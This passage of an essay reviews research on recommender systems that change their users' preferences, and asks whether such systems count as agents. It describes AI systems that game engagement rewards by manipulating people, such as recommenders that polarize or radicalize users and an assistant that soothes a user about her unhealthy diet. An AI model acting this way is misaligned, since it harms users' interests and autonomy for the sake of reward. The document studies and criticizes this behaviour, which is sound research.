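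Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path.

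They suggest three ways to estimate the preferences a user would have had:

- simulate what would happen under a default recommender that the designers trust;
- use a rule for how preferences usually develop;
- assume that preferences stay as they are.

They tested these on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where the outer loop now scored recommenders by the preferences users would have had. Across 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly than under the ordinary score, and accuracy was about the same. All three versions worked similarly well. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, slowed the drift at first, but its recommenders became more accurate and eventually caused more drift.

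None of the methods stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, the posts a user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalizing, so a recommender would radicalize the user even with no incentive to do so.

The method also requires a correct causal diagram and some way to observe preferences. Beyond a single step, designers can't identify from experiments alone how much of an effect came through the user's preferences, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

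Designers must also decide which parts of a person the recommender should have no incentive to change, which is a moral choice. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to change users' interests but let the recommender build loyalty to the site, assuming that loyalty reflects good service. The European Commission is concerned that people return to TikTok compulsively, and an objective designed to prevent that would also have to remove the incentive to build loyalty.

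### Predicting and penalizing changes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting, before launch, how a recommender would change its users, and then training it to avoid suspicious changes.

They start with records of the slates people saw and the items they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's next preferences, u. An assumed formula then gives the chance that the user picks item x:

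P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β x·u)

The product x·u is larger when the item matches the user's preferences better, and β sets how consistently people choose what they prefer. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices fit the recorded ones, so the network learns how preferences change without observing them. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a slate, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

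The next step is to decide which predicted changes are worrying. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" and treat any large departure from them as a warning, without defining which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural shift, which is how the preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, this would be the path of someone who could consider all the available content for themselves. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers approximate it with a recommender that picks slates at random.

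They measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, vₜ is their preferences under the safe shift, and E is the expected value. The distance is large when users value what they chose only because the recommender changed them.

In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and x·u is the cosine of the angle between them. If a user who started at 130° has moved to 150° and chooses an item there, the item is worth 1.00 under the current preferences and 0.94 under the initial ones, so the step adds 0.06 to the distance. If the recommender has moved the same user to 270° and the user chooses an item there, the values are 1.00 and −0.77, so the step adds 1.77.

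During training, the researchers subtract the two distances from engagement. This amounts to adding up the value of the chosen items under three sets of preferences (current, initial and natural), which they weight equally.

The simulated users started near 130° and chose most consistently around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers trained myopic recommenders with γ at 0 and long-horizon ones with γ at 0.99. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

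| Value of chosen items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalized policy had the best summed score. The myopic policy scored 40% worse than the penalized one, and the ordinary reinforcement-learning policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one. The ordinary policy got the most engagement, but it concentrated users' preferences in one region, and the items users chose had slightly negative value by their initial standards. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

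The 40% gap makes the penalized policy look better than it is, because the researchers trained it to maximize the same sum they used to score it. The policy got about 30% less engagement than ordinary reinforcement learning and 8% less than the myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company paid through advertising would notice it.

The figures in the table also rely on exact knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company has. When the researchers trained and scored policies with the learned network instead, the network correctly ranked the penalized policy higher. It estimated that policy's score at 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52. But it estimated the unpenalized, manipulative policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36.

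Real people might not behave like these simulated users, whose preferences move towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. The researchers also deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation. Their method needs the formula for how people choose, and although it still worked when the formula was somewhat wrong, larger errors made it worse. The penalty is cautious by design, so it would discourage a recommender from getting someone interested in astronomy just as much as from getting them interested in a conspiracy theory.

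### Before or after the change?

Adding up three sets of preferences is a way of hedging between them, but it does not settle whether a company should judge a change by the user's preferences before it or after it.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper considers whether to judge a recommender by a user's preferences before or after it changes them. In one example, a user named Bob has not yet seen any conspiracy theories and wants the system never to show them, even if he would come to like them. Once he believes them, he wants the system always to show them, even if he were to lose interest. No policy is best by both standards. Most people would side with the original Bob, but the reward values alone don't justify that choice. They would be the same if the system had made a good recommendation, such as difficult novels that he disliked at first and later loved.

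The researchers compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Preferences used to score the system | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's current ones at each moment | It pays to convert Bob. |
| The user's final ones | Bob's initial objections don't count at all. |
| The user's initial ones | The system can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown. |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly. |
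| Current ones, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing. |
| Current ones, for the next response only | Clickbait can still win. |
| One set that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it. |
| Every set the user could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes. |

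Reinforcement learning on clicks rewards a recommender for matching what the user wants at the time of each click. The path-specific objective and the natural-shift penalty instead use as their standard how the user would have developed without the recommender.

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can still lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there however unhappy he became, because it wouldn't count unhappiness that developed later.

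The last objective in the table comes closest to a safe rule, but it often forbids every action. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system may not be worth building if it has no clearly beneficial action to take. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### When people don't want what they click on

The problem arises even if nobody's preferences change, because people can want different things at the same moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host refills the bowl to please the guest, who may have hoped the host would take it away.

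One model treats a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether the user stays.

Suppose each item is worth 1.2 to system 2 and takes time that would be worth 1.0 elsewhere. After each item, there is a 10% chance that further items are worth nothing to system 2. On average, the user gets ten useful items per visit, for a net gain of 2.0. The user then watches an average of p/(1 − p) more items on impulse, where p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, and loses 1.0 on each.

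| Chance that an item appeals to impulse | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 12.3 | −0.3 |

As the posts become more tempting, visits get longer and less worthwhile. When temptation reaches 70%, the user foresees that visits will do more harm than good and stops coming. A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. A company that also predicted quitting would serve its users only slightly better, because it could still raise the temptation to just under two-thirds, where a visit is worth almost nothing to them.

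Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy, so its mistake comes from treating behaviour as preference rather than from greed. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and well-being, but the company can't tell from session length alone whether a change has improved well-being.

Users can try to correct the recommender themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this takes, using a model in which system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this person would listen for 10 minutes after starting the singer's songs and 4 minutes after starting calm music. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will prefer the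 singer unless the person starts those songs less than 40% of the time they come up. Each time the person refuses one, they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm toward their own goals only if they look far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm's objective prevails. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to reject a song, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. The result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm responds correctly to what users do. The European Commission has complained that TikTok's "not interested" button may barely change the feed, in which case this assumption would fail.

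### Surveys, long-term value and topic controls

Platforms already survey some users. YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day, and Facebook has asked whether a post is "good for the world". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies use the answers from a small share of users to predict how everyone else would answer. Surveys cost far more than engagement data for the same amount of information, so companies generally give them a smaller role in ranking.

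Survey answers are better evidence than clicks of what users want on reflection, but optimizing for them doesn't remove the incentive to change users. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an assistant trained to maximize the future satisfaction of Alice, who has asked for help eating healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with her unhealthy diet. A recommender that maximized survey scores over several months could similarly raise them by lowering users' standards.

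Moehring and colleagues wrote their report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, as part of a working group that also included Narayanan and Stray. Legislators have often responded to concerns about recommenders by promoting chronological feeds. The group considers this a false choice and recommends that platforms:

- offer users a choice of recommenders, at least one of which serves their long-term value;
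- give minors such a recommender by default, or one without personalization if the platform doesn't know enough about what benefits them;
- publish ranking weights and the measures by which they judge their product teams;
- continuously run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by people's deliberate, forward-looking ("system 2") wishes. It ranks the evidence for those wishes, starting with settings that users choose themselves, then the accounts they follow and their survey answers, and then predictions based on such information. If many users regret their time on a platform or report losing control, the institute treats this as a sign that the design is failing them.

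In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, the institute has picked one set of preferences as the correct one. That choice is defensible, but someone who has used a feed for years states their wishes after the feed has influenced them. The year-long experiments would detect slow harms that two-week tests miss, but if a company judged the results by retention, they could also help it select versions that slowly make people more dependent. Publication and audits are therefore an important part of the proposal.

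Meta has given users more ways to say what they want to see. Instagram began testing a feature called Your Algorithm on its short videos in October 2025 and brought it to the main feed in 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users can edit a list of topics, which Instagram first fills in from their past activity. Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, wrote that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this stopped working as recommendations took over.

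Meta announced a version for Facebook on 13 October 2026 but did not say which countries would get it or when (Kurir, *Facebook menja algoritam*). According to Kumari's *Tired of AI slop?* (2026), users choose topics for their feed and videos, and can explain in their own words what they want more or less of. A large language model interprets the request, so someone can ask for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos. Meta says the recommendations can adapt within the same session.

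This gives users the kind of low-effort, explicit signal that makes steering easier in Shirali's model. But Facebook combines the requests with its existing signals, and its ranking still determines what appears. If someone asks for fewer promotional videos but still watches them, Facebook receives conflicting signals.

Many people may never use the feature. Social Media Today predicts that Instagram users won't, though it offers no data, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that only a fraction of users typically adopt such controls. People who don't use them will keep getting a feed based on what they watch and click on.

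## Testing recommenders against definitions of agency

Whether a recommender with an incentive to change its users is an agent depends on the definition of agency, and on how much of the surrounding company counts as part of the recommender. Four candidates cover most of the range:

- a click predictor, trained on immediate responses and left unchanged until engineers retrain it;
- a bandit such as LinUCB, which updates its estimates as responses arrive;
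- a long-return recommender such as SlateQ, which ranks items by learned estimates of future engagement;
- the whole platform, meaning the models, the engineers who retrain them and the A/B tests that decide which versions survive.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several ways to predict a thing's behaviour. With the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is built. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this view, it makes sense to call something an agent when its behaviour is easier to predict with the intentional stance.

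Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but assuming that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat can be described either as a mechanism or as having a goal, because "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without searching ahead. A physical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

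As with the policy network, nobody can forecast a click predictor's feed by reading the model's weights, but a video creator who assumes that the feed "wants" clicks can guess that a provocative thumbnail will do well. A bandit also "wants" information, which explains why it sometimes shows an unfamiliar article. A long-return recommender "wants" people to come back, which explains why it might pass over clickbait. Outsiders will find that goal harder to use, since few people know which videos bring viewers back next week. A whole platform can be treated as if it wanted growth, which is how investors and journalists already talk about companies. The intentional stance therefore works for all four candidates, and it may work best for the click predictor, which looks least far ahead.

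Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_device is the probability of the observed choices if the system is a "device", one that follows some rule from inputs to outputs. M_agent is the probability of those choices if the system is pursuing some goal with occasional mistakes. M_device is an average over many possible rules, and M_agent is an average over many possible goals. The formula assumes that agent and device were equally likely beforehand.

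They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while under the agent explanation it could head for one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

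The same calculation applies to a simplified recommender. Suppose it serves 20 kinds of user and chooses between two topics five times for each kind. It always picks the topic that earns more engagement in the long run.

- A device explanation has to learn a separate rule for each kind of user. With no prior assumptions, it gives five identical choices a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, which is 1/6. For all 20 kinds, the probability is (1/6)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion.
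- An agent explanation with four equally likely goals, only one of which fits, gives all 100 choices a probability of about 1/4 × 1/101, or 1 in 404. The factor 1/101 comes from not knowing beforehand how often the agent makes mistakes.

The odds are about 9 trillion to 1 that the recommender is an agent. A click predictor that always picked the topic with more immediate clicks would get the same odds if "clicks now" were one of the four goals. The method is therefore better at identifying which goal fits a recommender than at distinguishing agents from non-agents.

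The method's result also depends on the observer's list of goals and on whether the observer can tell which choices serve them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. On a real feed, an observer would need a good model of users to predict what a recommender that maximizes long-run engagement would do. The method is harder still to apply to a whole platform, because it assumes a clearly identified system that takes one input and returns one output at each step.

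### Training on later consequences

How a system learned is evidence about whether it is an agent, as is its observed behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends calling reinforcement-learning systems "agents" and argues that systems trained by supervised learning are not agents. Both kinds learn to produce suitable outputs for their inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin adds a requirement about consequences. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, so it can produce systems that use their outputs to bring about better inputs later, whereas supervised learning only improves the response to each input separately.

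By this standard, a recommender trained on long returns is an agent, but a click predictor isn't. In the two-topic example, the long-return recommender shows topic B to a new user because B makes that user more likely to click later. It uses its output to improve its future inputs, as the argument requires.

The bandit is a doubtful case. It learns by trial and error, and it chooses some articles for what it will learn from them. But it assumes that its choices don't change the reader, so it can't use those choices to make readers easier to please.

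Spotify's 60-day podcast method is hard to classify under any definition of agency that depends on the type of training. Like the click predictor, it is trained by supervised learning, but its score favours shows that people come back to for two months, which is close to what the long-return recommender rewards. A/B tests on retention raise the same difficulty for the whole platform, because they are not reinforcement learning but still select versions by what happens weeks after a recommendation.

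### Changing the world and retraining

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. This test doesn't depend on what the training method is called.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will stay the same size if the pipe gets wider.

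A trained reinforcement-learning policy will generally behave as before if the world changes after the policy is fixed, but the same training process will produce a different policy if the world changes before training. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent and that the finished policy, in general, is not. A bandit that never stops learning is closer to the mouse, because it can adapt without engineers retraining it.

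#### The two-topic recommender in two worlds

In the two-topic example, the click rate for A is always 50%, while the rate for B starts at 30% and rises with each showing. In a second version, recommendations don't affect later preferences, so the rate for B stays at 30% however often the service shows it. Engineers retrain each recommender from scratch in both versions, using logs that include some users who have already seen three B videos.

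| Recommender | New user, interest in B can grow | New user, interest fixed | User who has seen three B videos, interest can grow | User who has seen three B videos, interest fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor | A | A | B | A |
| Bandit, apart from exploration | A | A | B | A |
| Long-return recommender, γ = 0.9 | B | A | B | A |

All three recommenders learn different policies in the two worlds. The user who has seen three B videos clicks on B 60% of the time in one world and 30% in the other. Any competent predictor will therefore treat that user differently in each world, in response to a change that has already happened.

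The click predictor and the long-return recommender treat the new user differently. B gets 30% of clicks from this user in both worlds, so the worlds differ only in the later effect of showing B. The click predictor shows A in both. The long-return recommender switches from B to A when B can no longer change the user, so it was showing B to bring about that change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploited tampering with the same kind of comparison, but they count a difference in any situation. The click predictor would therefore meet their definition because of its choice for the user who has seen three B videos, if the definition didn't also require tampering to be learnable. Comparing choices only for users whose current tastes are the same in both worlds excludes the click predictor more directly.

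The definitions also differ in scope. Kenton and colleagues allow any change in how actions affect the world, to find out whether there is an agent at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans change only the link from recommendations to preferences, to find out whether a recommender exploits it. A recommender that exploits this link therefore comes from a training process that meets Kenton and colleagues' definition, but a process can meet that definition without producing such a recommender. For example, if people start to dislike clickbait, retraining a click predictor will change its policy, so the click predictor and its training form an agent that pursues clicks without any incentive to change preferences.

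A platform can pass the same test through its A/B experiments, even if none of the versions it compares was trained to look ahead. Suppose version P of a feed gets clicks on 40% of posts throughout a month-long experiment. Version Q starts at 39% but makes users more interested in what it shows, so it averages 41% over the month, and the company keeps Q. If recommendations couldn't change preferences, Q would stay at 39% and the company would keep P.

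#### Ends and means

Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether a system pursues something for its own sake or as a means. In the two-topic case, suppose that showing B still increased people's interest in B, but this interest no longer led to clicks. After retraining, the long-return recommender would go back to A. Interest in B is therefore a means to clicks, which the recommender pursues for their own sake.

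Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a recommender that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed as a safe design. It earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so changing the user's actual opinions should not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues argue that this depends on how the model was built. If engineers built it from past users' clicks, its predictions will reflect how those users' opinions changed after they saw recommended posts. Changing how people react to posts would then change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Two companies could draw the same diagram of their recommenders but get different results because they built their models differently.

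Spotify's method shows how this test can differ from Butlin's. In the earlier example, the history show beat the interview show by 0.36 to 0.20 because listeners would return to it on more days. Suppose all those later days came from habits formed by the first listen. If listening formed no habits, retraining would set the later days to zero and the interview show would win by 0.10 to 0.06. Spotify's model together with its training is therefore an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, even though the learning is supervised.

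The test is hard to run on a real service because no company can stop its users' tastes from responding to what they see. The comparison has to happen in a simulator, which may model people wrongly. The proofs also assume that agents always find the best policy after a change. A weakly trained recommender might show A in both worlds because it didn't find the better policy in training, even though the incentive was present.

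### Agency by degrees

Chan and colleagues, who treat agency as a matter of degree, name four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination. Underspecification means that the system works out for itself how to reach a goal. Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the searches and read the papers, but could give a more agentic system just the topic. Directness of impact means that the system acts without a human in between, and goal-directedness means that it behaves as if it had a measurable objective. Long-term planning means that it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

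Recommenders score high on directness because nobody reviews their recommendations before users see them, though users still decide what to watch. They also score high on goal-directedness because they have a numerical objective. They differ from one another more on the other two criteria. Engineers tell a click predictor to find posts a user will click on, but leave it to work out which posts those are. A recommender that optimizes long-term engagement must also work out what kind of experience will bring the user back, which its engineers may not know.

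On long-term planning, a click predictor scores close to zero. A bandit scores a little higher because it explores now to choose better later. A long-return recommender scores well if its horizon is long, even if it never compares possible futures while serving a request, because the characteristic concerns how a system is designed and trained. This standard is looser than the one in Carlsmith's argument.

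Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems able to make decisions over long horizons in open-ended environments, without human intervention, had not yet been widely deployed to the public. Kuaishou's RLUR already fit part of that description. It served a very large number of people and optimized return visits over many sessions, but it only chose the weights for ranking videos, so its environment was hardly open-ended.

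A whole platform meets some criteria for agency better than others. A manager can ask for higher retention without specifying how to achieve it, and retention tests measure effects over weeks. But engineers approve the changes, so the part of the platform with the longest time horizon acts less directly. Treating the platform as one agent also conflicts with the idea Chan and colleagues borrow from economics, in which a "principal" delegates tasks to an "agent", because the platform contains both the principal (the company) and the agent (the recommender).

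Carlsmith's two conditions, agentic planning and strategic awareness, are the most demanding. Click predictors and bandits meet neither. Long-return recommenders usually rely on learned values, so it is unclear whether they plan. The VK music system does plan, because it compares possible continuations of a session. None of the published systems appears to have a model of the effects of gaining or losing power. A platform meets both conditions, but only because of the people who work there.

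| Test | Click predictor | Bandit | Long-return recommender | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: do goals help predict it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outsiders find the goal hard to use | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: do goals explain its choices better than a rule? | Yes, if "clicks now" is on the list of goals | Probably, with exploration treated as mistakes | Yes, if the observer has a good model of users | Hard to apply |
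| Butlin: does it learn from later effects of its outputs? | No | Doubtful | Yes | By the same reasoning, yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would the running system adapt by itself? | No | Yes, for clicks | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt with its training included? | Yes, for clicks | Yes, for clicks | Yes, for clicks and for changes in preferences | Yes, for whatever its tests measure |
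| Chan and colleagues: how much agency? | Some | Slightly more | Considerable, if the horizon is long | Considerable, but people approve the changes |
| Carlsmith: planning and strategic awareness? | Neither | Neither | Planning unclear, no awareness | Both, through its staff |

### Where the agent is

The answers for the long-return recommender depend on whether training counts as part of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent depends on choices like this one. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that judging each of these four properties requires a prior choice that nothing about the system itself settles.

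The boundary between agent and environment is the clearest case for recommenders. Abel and colleagues repeat an example in which the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers. In YouTube's REINFORCE system, most of the network updates a summary of the user, and the final part picks videos. If the boundary encloses only the final part, the summary belongs to the environment.

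Whether a recommender adapts also depends on which description we choose. After someone watches an astronomy video, the feed offers more astronomy. This is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if we treat the model as a fixed function that always returns the same slate for the same history, and both descriptions are accurate.

Drawing an agent's boundary in the wrong place can hide an incentive. Kenton and colleagues show this with actor-critic learning, in which a critic forecasts the reward from each action and an actor chooses the action with the best forecast. The critic's only objective is to forecast accurately, and the actor's is to follow the forecasts. An analyst who treats the critic as the sole agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its environment. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect because the actor and critic together do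 try to influence it. Modelling the two as separate agents is accurate, and so is a simpler diagram that treats them as one agent.

A platform can favour versions that change its users even if none of its parts aims to change them. Suppose a click model is trained only to predict clicks accurately, a sorting step puts the highest scores first, and an engineer keeps the version with better retention. An audit of the click model alone would find no incentive to change users.

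Widening the system's boundary also brings in the engineers and managers, who have plans and can be held responsible for them. Chan and colleagues compare this responsibility to that of an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Calling the recommender an agent doesn't shift responsibility from these people to the software.

### Steering and manipulation

A recommender steers people when it moves what they do or want towards its objective, and it can do this without manipulating them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four considerations that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

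An incentive to influence people isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. The incentive may not be necessary either, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

In that paper, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. This definition doesn't attribute a mind to the system. It is meant to separate accidental influence from a systematic pattern, and the paper suggests that Kenton and colleagues' test could help. If a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence over someone, the influence looks planned.

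The paper also summarizes a definition by Henry Ashton, based on criminal law, with four conditions. The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, which first showed left-wing users right-wing posts and then left-wing ones, meets some of them:

- It had alternatives, since it could choose among three sources at every step.
- It could partly observe the result. It recorded clicks, which rose, but not the user's opinions.
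- Whether it foresaw the result is doubtful. It had learned values for its actions, and a value doesn't contain a forecast that the user will become more partisan.
- The result benefited it, because polarized users clicked more.

Someone who thinks intent requires foresight would therefore hesitate to say that the recommender intended to polarize anyone, while someone who accepts the counterfactual test as evidence of intent would have fewer doubts.

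Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people cannot consent to or resist influence they don't notice. It is hard to measure because people asked whether a feed influenced them may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. The paper suggests measuring how well people understand the system instead. By that measure, nearly all recommenders are fairly covert, since hardly any users know why a particular post appeared, so covertness does little to distinguish one recommender from another.

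The paper cites a definition by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. If harm is instead measured against the person's original state, every lasting change starts to look harmful, including becoming better informed by the news. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also seems beneficial. Changing the default on organ donor forms, for example, greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to choose another option.

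A click predictor that keeps recommending weight-loss videos to someone who keeps watching them may harm that person, who may not know why the videos appear. But this is not manipulation in any sense that requires intent, because training gave the model no incentive to change anyone, and the model shows no sign of intent. In the SlateQ simulation, the recommender had an incentive to steer users towards topics with better documents. The steering helped them, and most people would call it a good recommendation.

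A whole platform might meet a looser standard that the paper attributes to the philosopher Baron, under which a manipulator needs only to pursue an aim while being reckless about how it achieves it. If managers push for retention, know that some of the gains may come from compulsive use, and don't investigate, they could be manipulating users by this standard even if no model in their system has learned a strategy for manipulating them.

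### The thermostat objection

A common objection to these tests is that thermostats pass them. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. By their definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

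Showing that a recommender meets a definition of agency tells us little if thermostats meet it too. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that some critics reject such definitions because, they argue, a thermostat only behaves as if it were an agent. The paper belongs to a line of research on "as-if" agency, whose proponents reply that simple systems are worth studying even if the critics are right that thermostats lack something important.

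Another reply is that agency comes in degrees. A thermostat has a little, a click predictor has more, and a long-return recommender has more still. Chan and colleagues can take this view because their four characteristics of agency all come in degrees. They also explain why some highly automatic machines don't count as agents. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, inside the factory. By contrast, a feed that leads people to follow new political accounts has effects well beyond the next click.

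Rating agency by degree describes recommenders better than a yes or no does, but it doesn't help someone decide which systems need special testing before launch, because the four characteristics have no common unit. A news bandit chooses thousands of articles an hour with no human check and optimizes only for the next click. Another system might plan a year of recommendations for each reader but wait for an editor to approve every one. The bandit scores higher on directness and the other system scores higher on planning, and the list provides no way to tell which has more agency overall.

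Some philosophers still look for a line between agents and non-agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent as something that can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. This definition would exclude an ordinary thermostat, but it is less clear that it would exclude a click predictor, which estimates how the user would respond to each post it could show. Those estimates look like a very small model of the outcomes of possible actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

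Abel and colleagues suggest that the choice of frame could rest on usefulness, meaning how well a description predicts or explains. For someone worried about user tampering, the useful frame includes training, and the question is whether the recommender would treat a new user differently if it couldn't change that user. This question has a definite answer for each recommender, but the answer also depends on the users. In the two-topic example, the recommender shows B to new users when γ is above about 0.69. If each showing of B raised its click rate by 5 percentage points instead of 10, the threshold would be about 0.81. The same software with γ at 0.75 would therefore have an incentive to change the more impressionable audience but not the other.

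## What the case implies for separating tools from planners

People who separate tools from agents usually want to predict which kind companies will build and whether the safer kind would be good enough. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that tools would be good enough. He was reviewing the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and he thought it had simply assumed that a very intelligent system would be an agent.

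Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and explains the result to the user, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He thought nearly all software could run as a tool, because scoring the options and acting on them are separate steps. He also thought a tool would have no reason to trick anyone.

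A feed has the same two steps, since X's code scores posts before it displays them. But a driver tells Google Maps where to go, so the score measures something the driver asked for, whereas X decides how much a reply or a like counts. Displaying the slate is also the action that produces the clicks. A tool version of SlateQ might show a user that the sensational clip usually leads to 5 minutes of watching that evening and the documentary to 20, and then let the user choose how to sort them. A feed displays the slate without the forecasts. By Karnofsky's test, even a system that predicts only immediate clicks acts as an agent once it runs a feed.

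### What companies gain from agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools would lose to agents in the market even if they were safer. One reason is that waiting for a person's approval slows decisions. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Another is that as the software improves, the person starts to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first used the program to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among its suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

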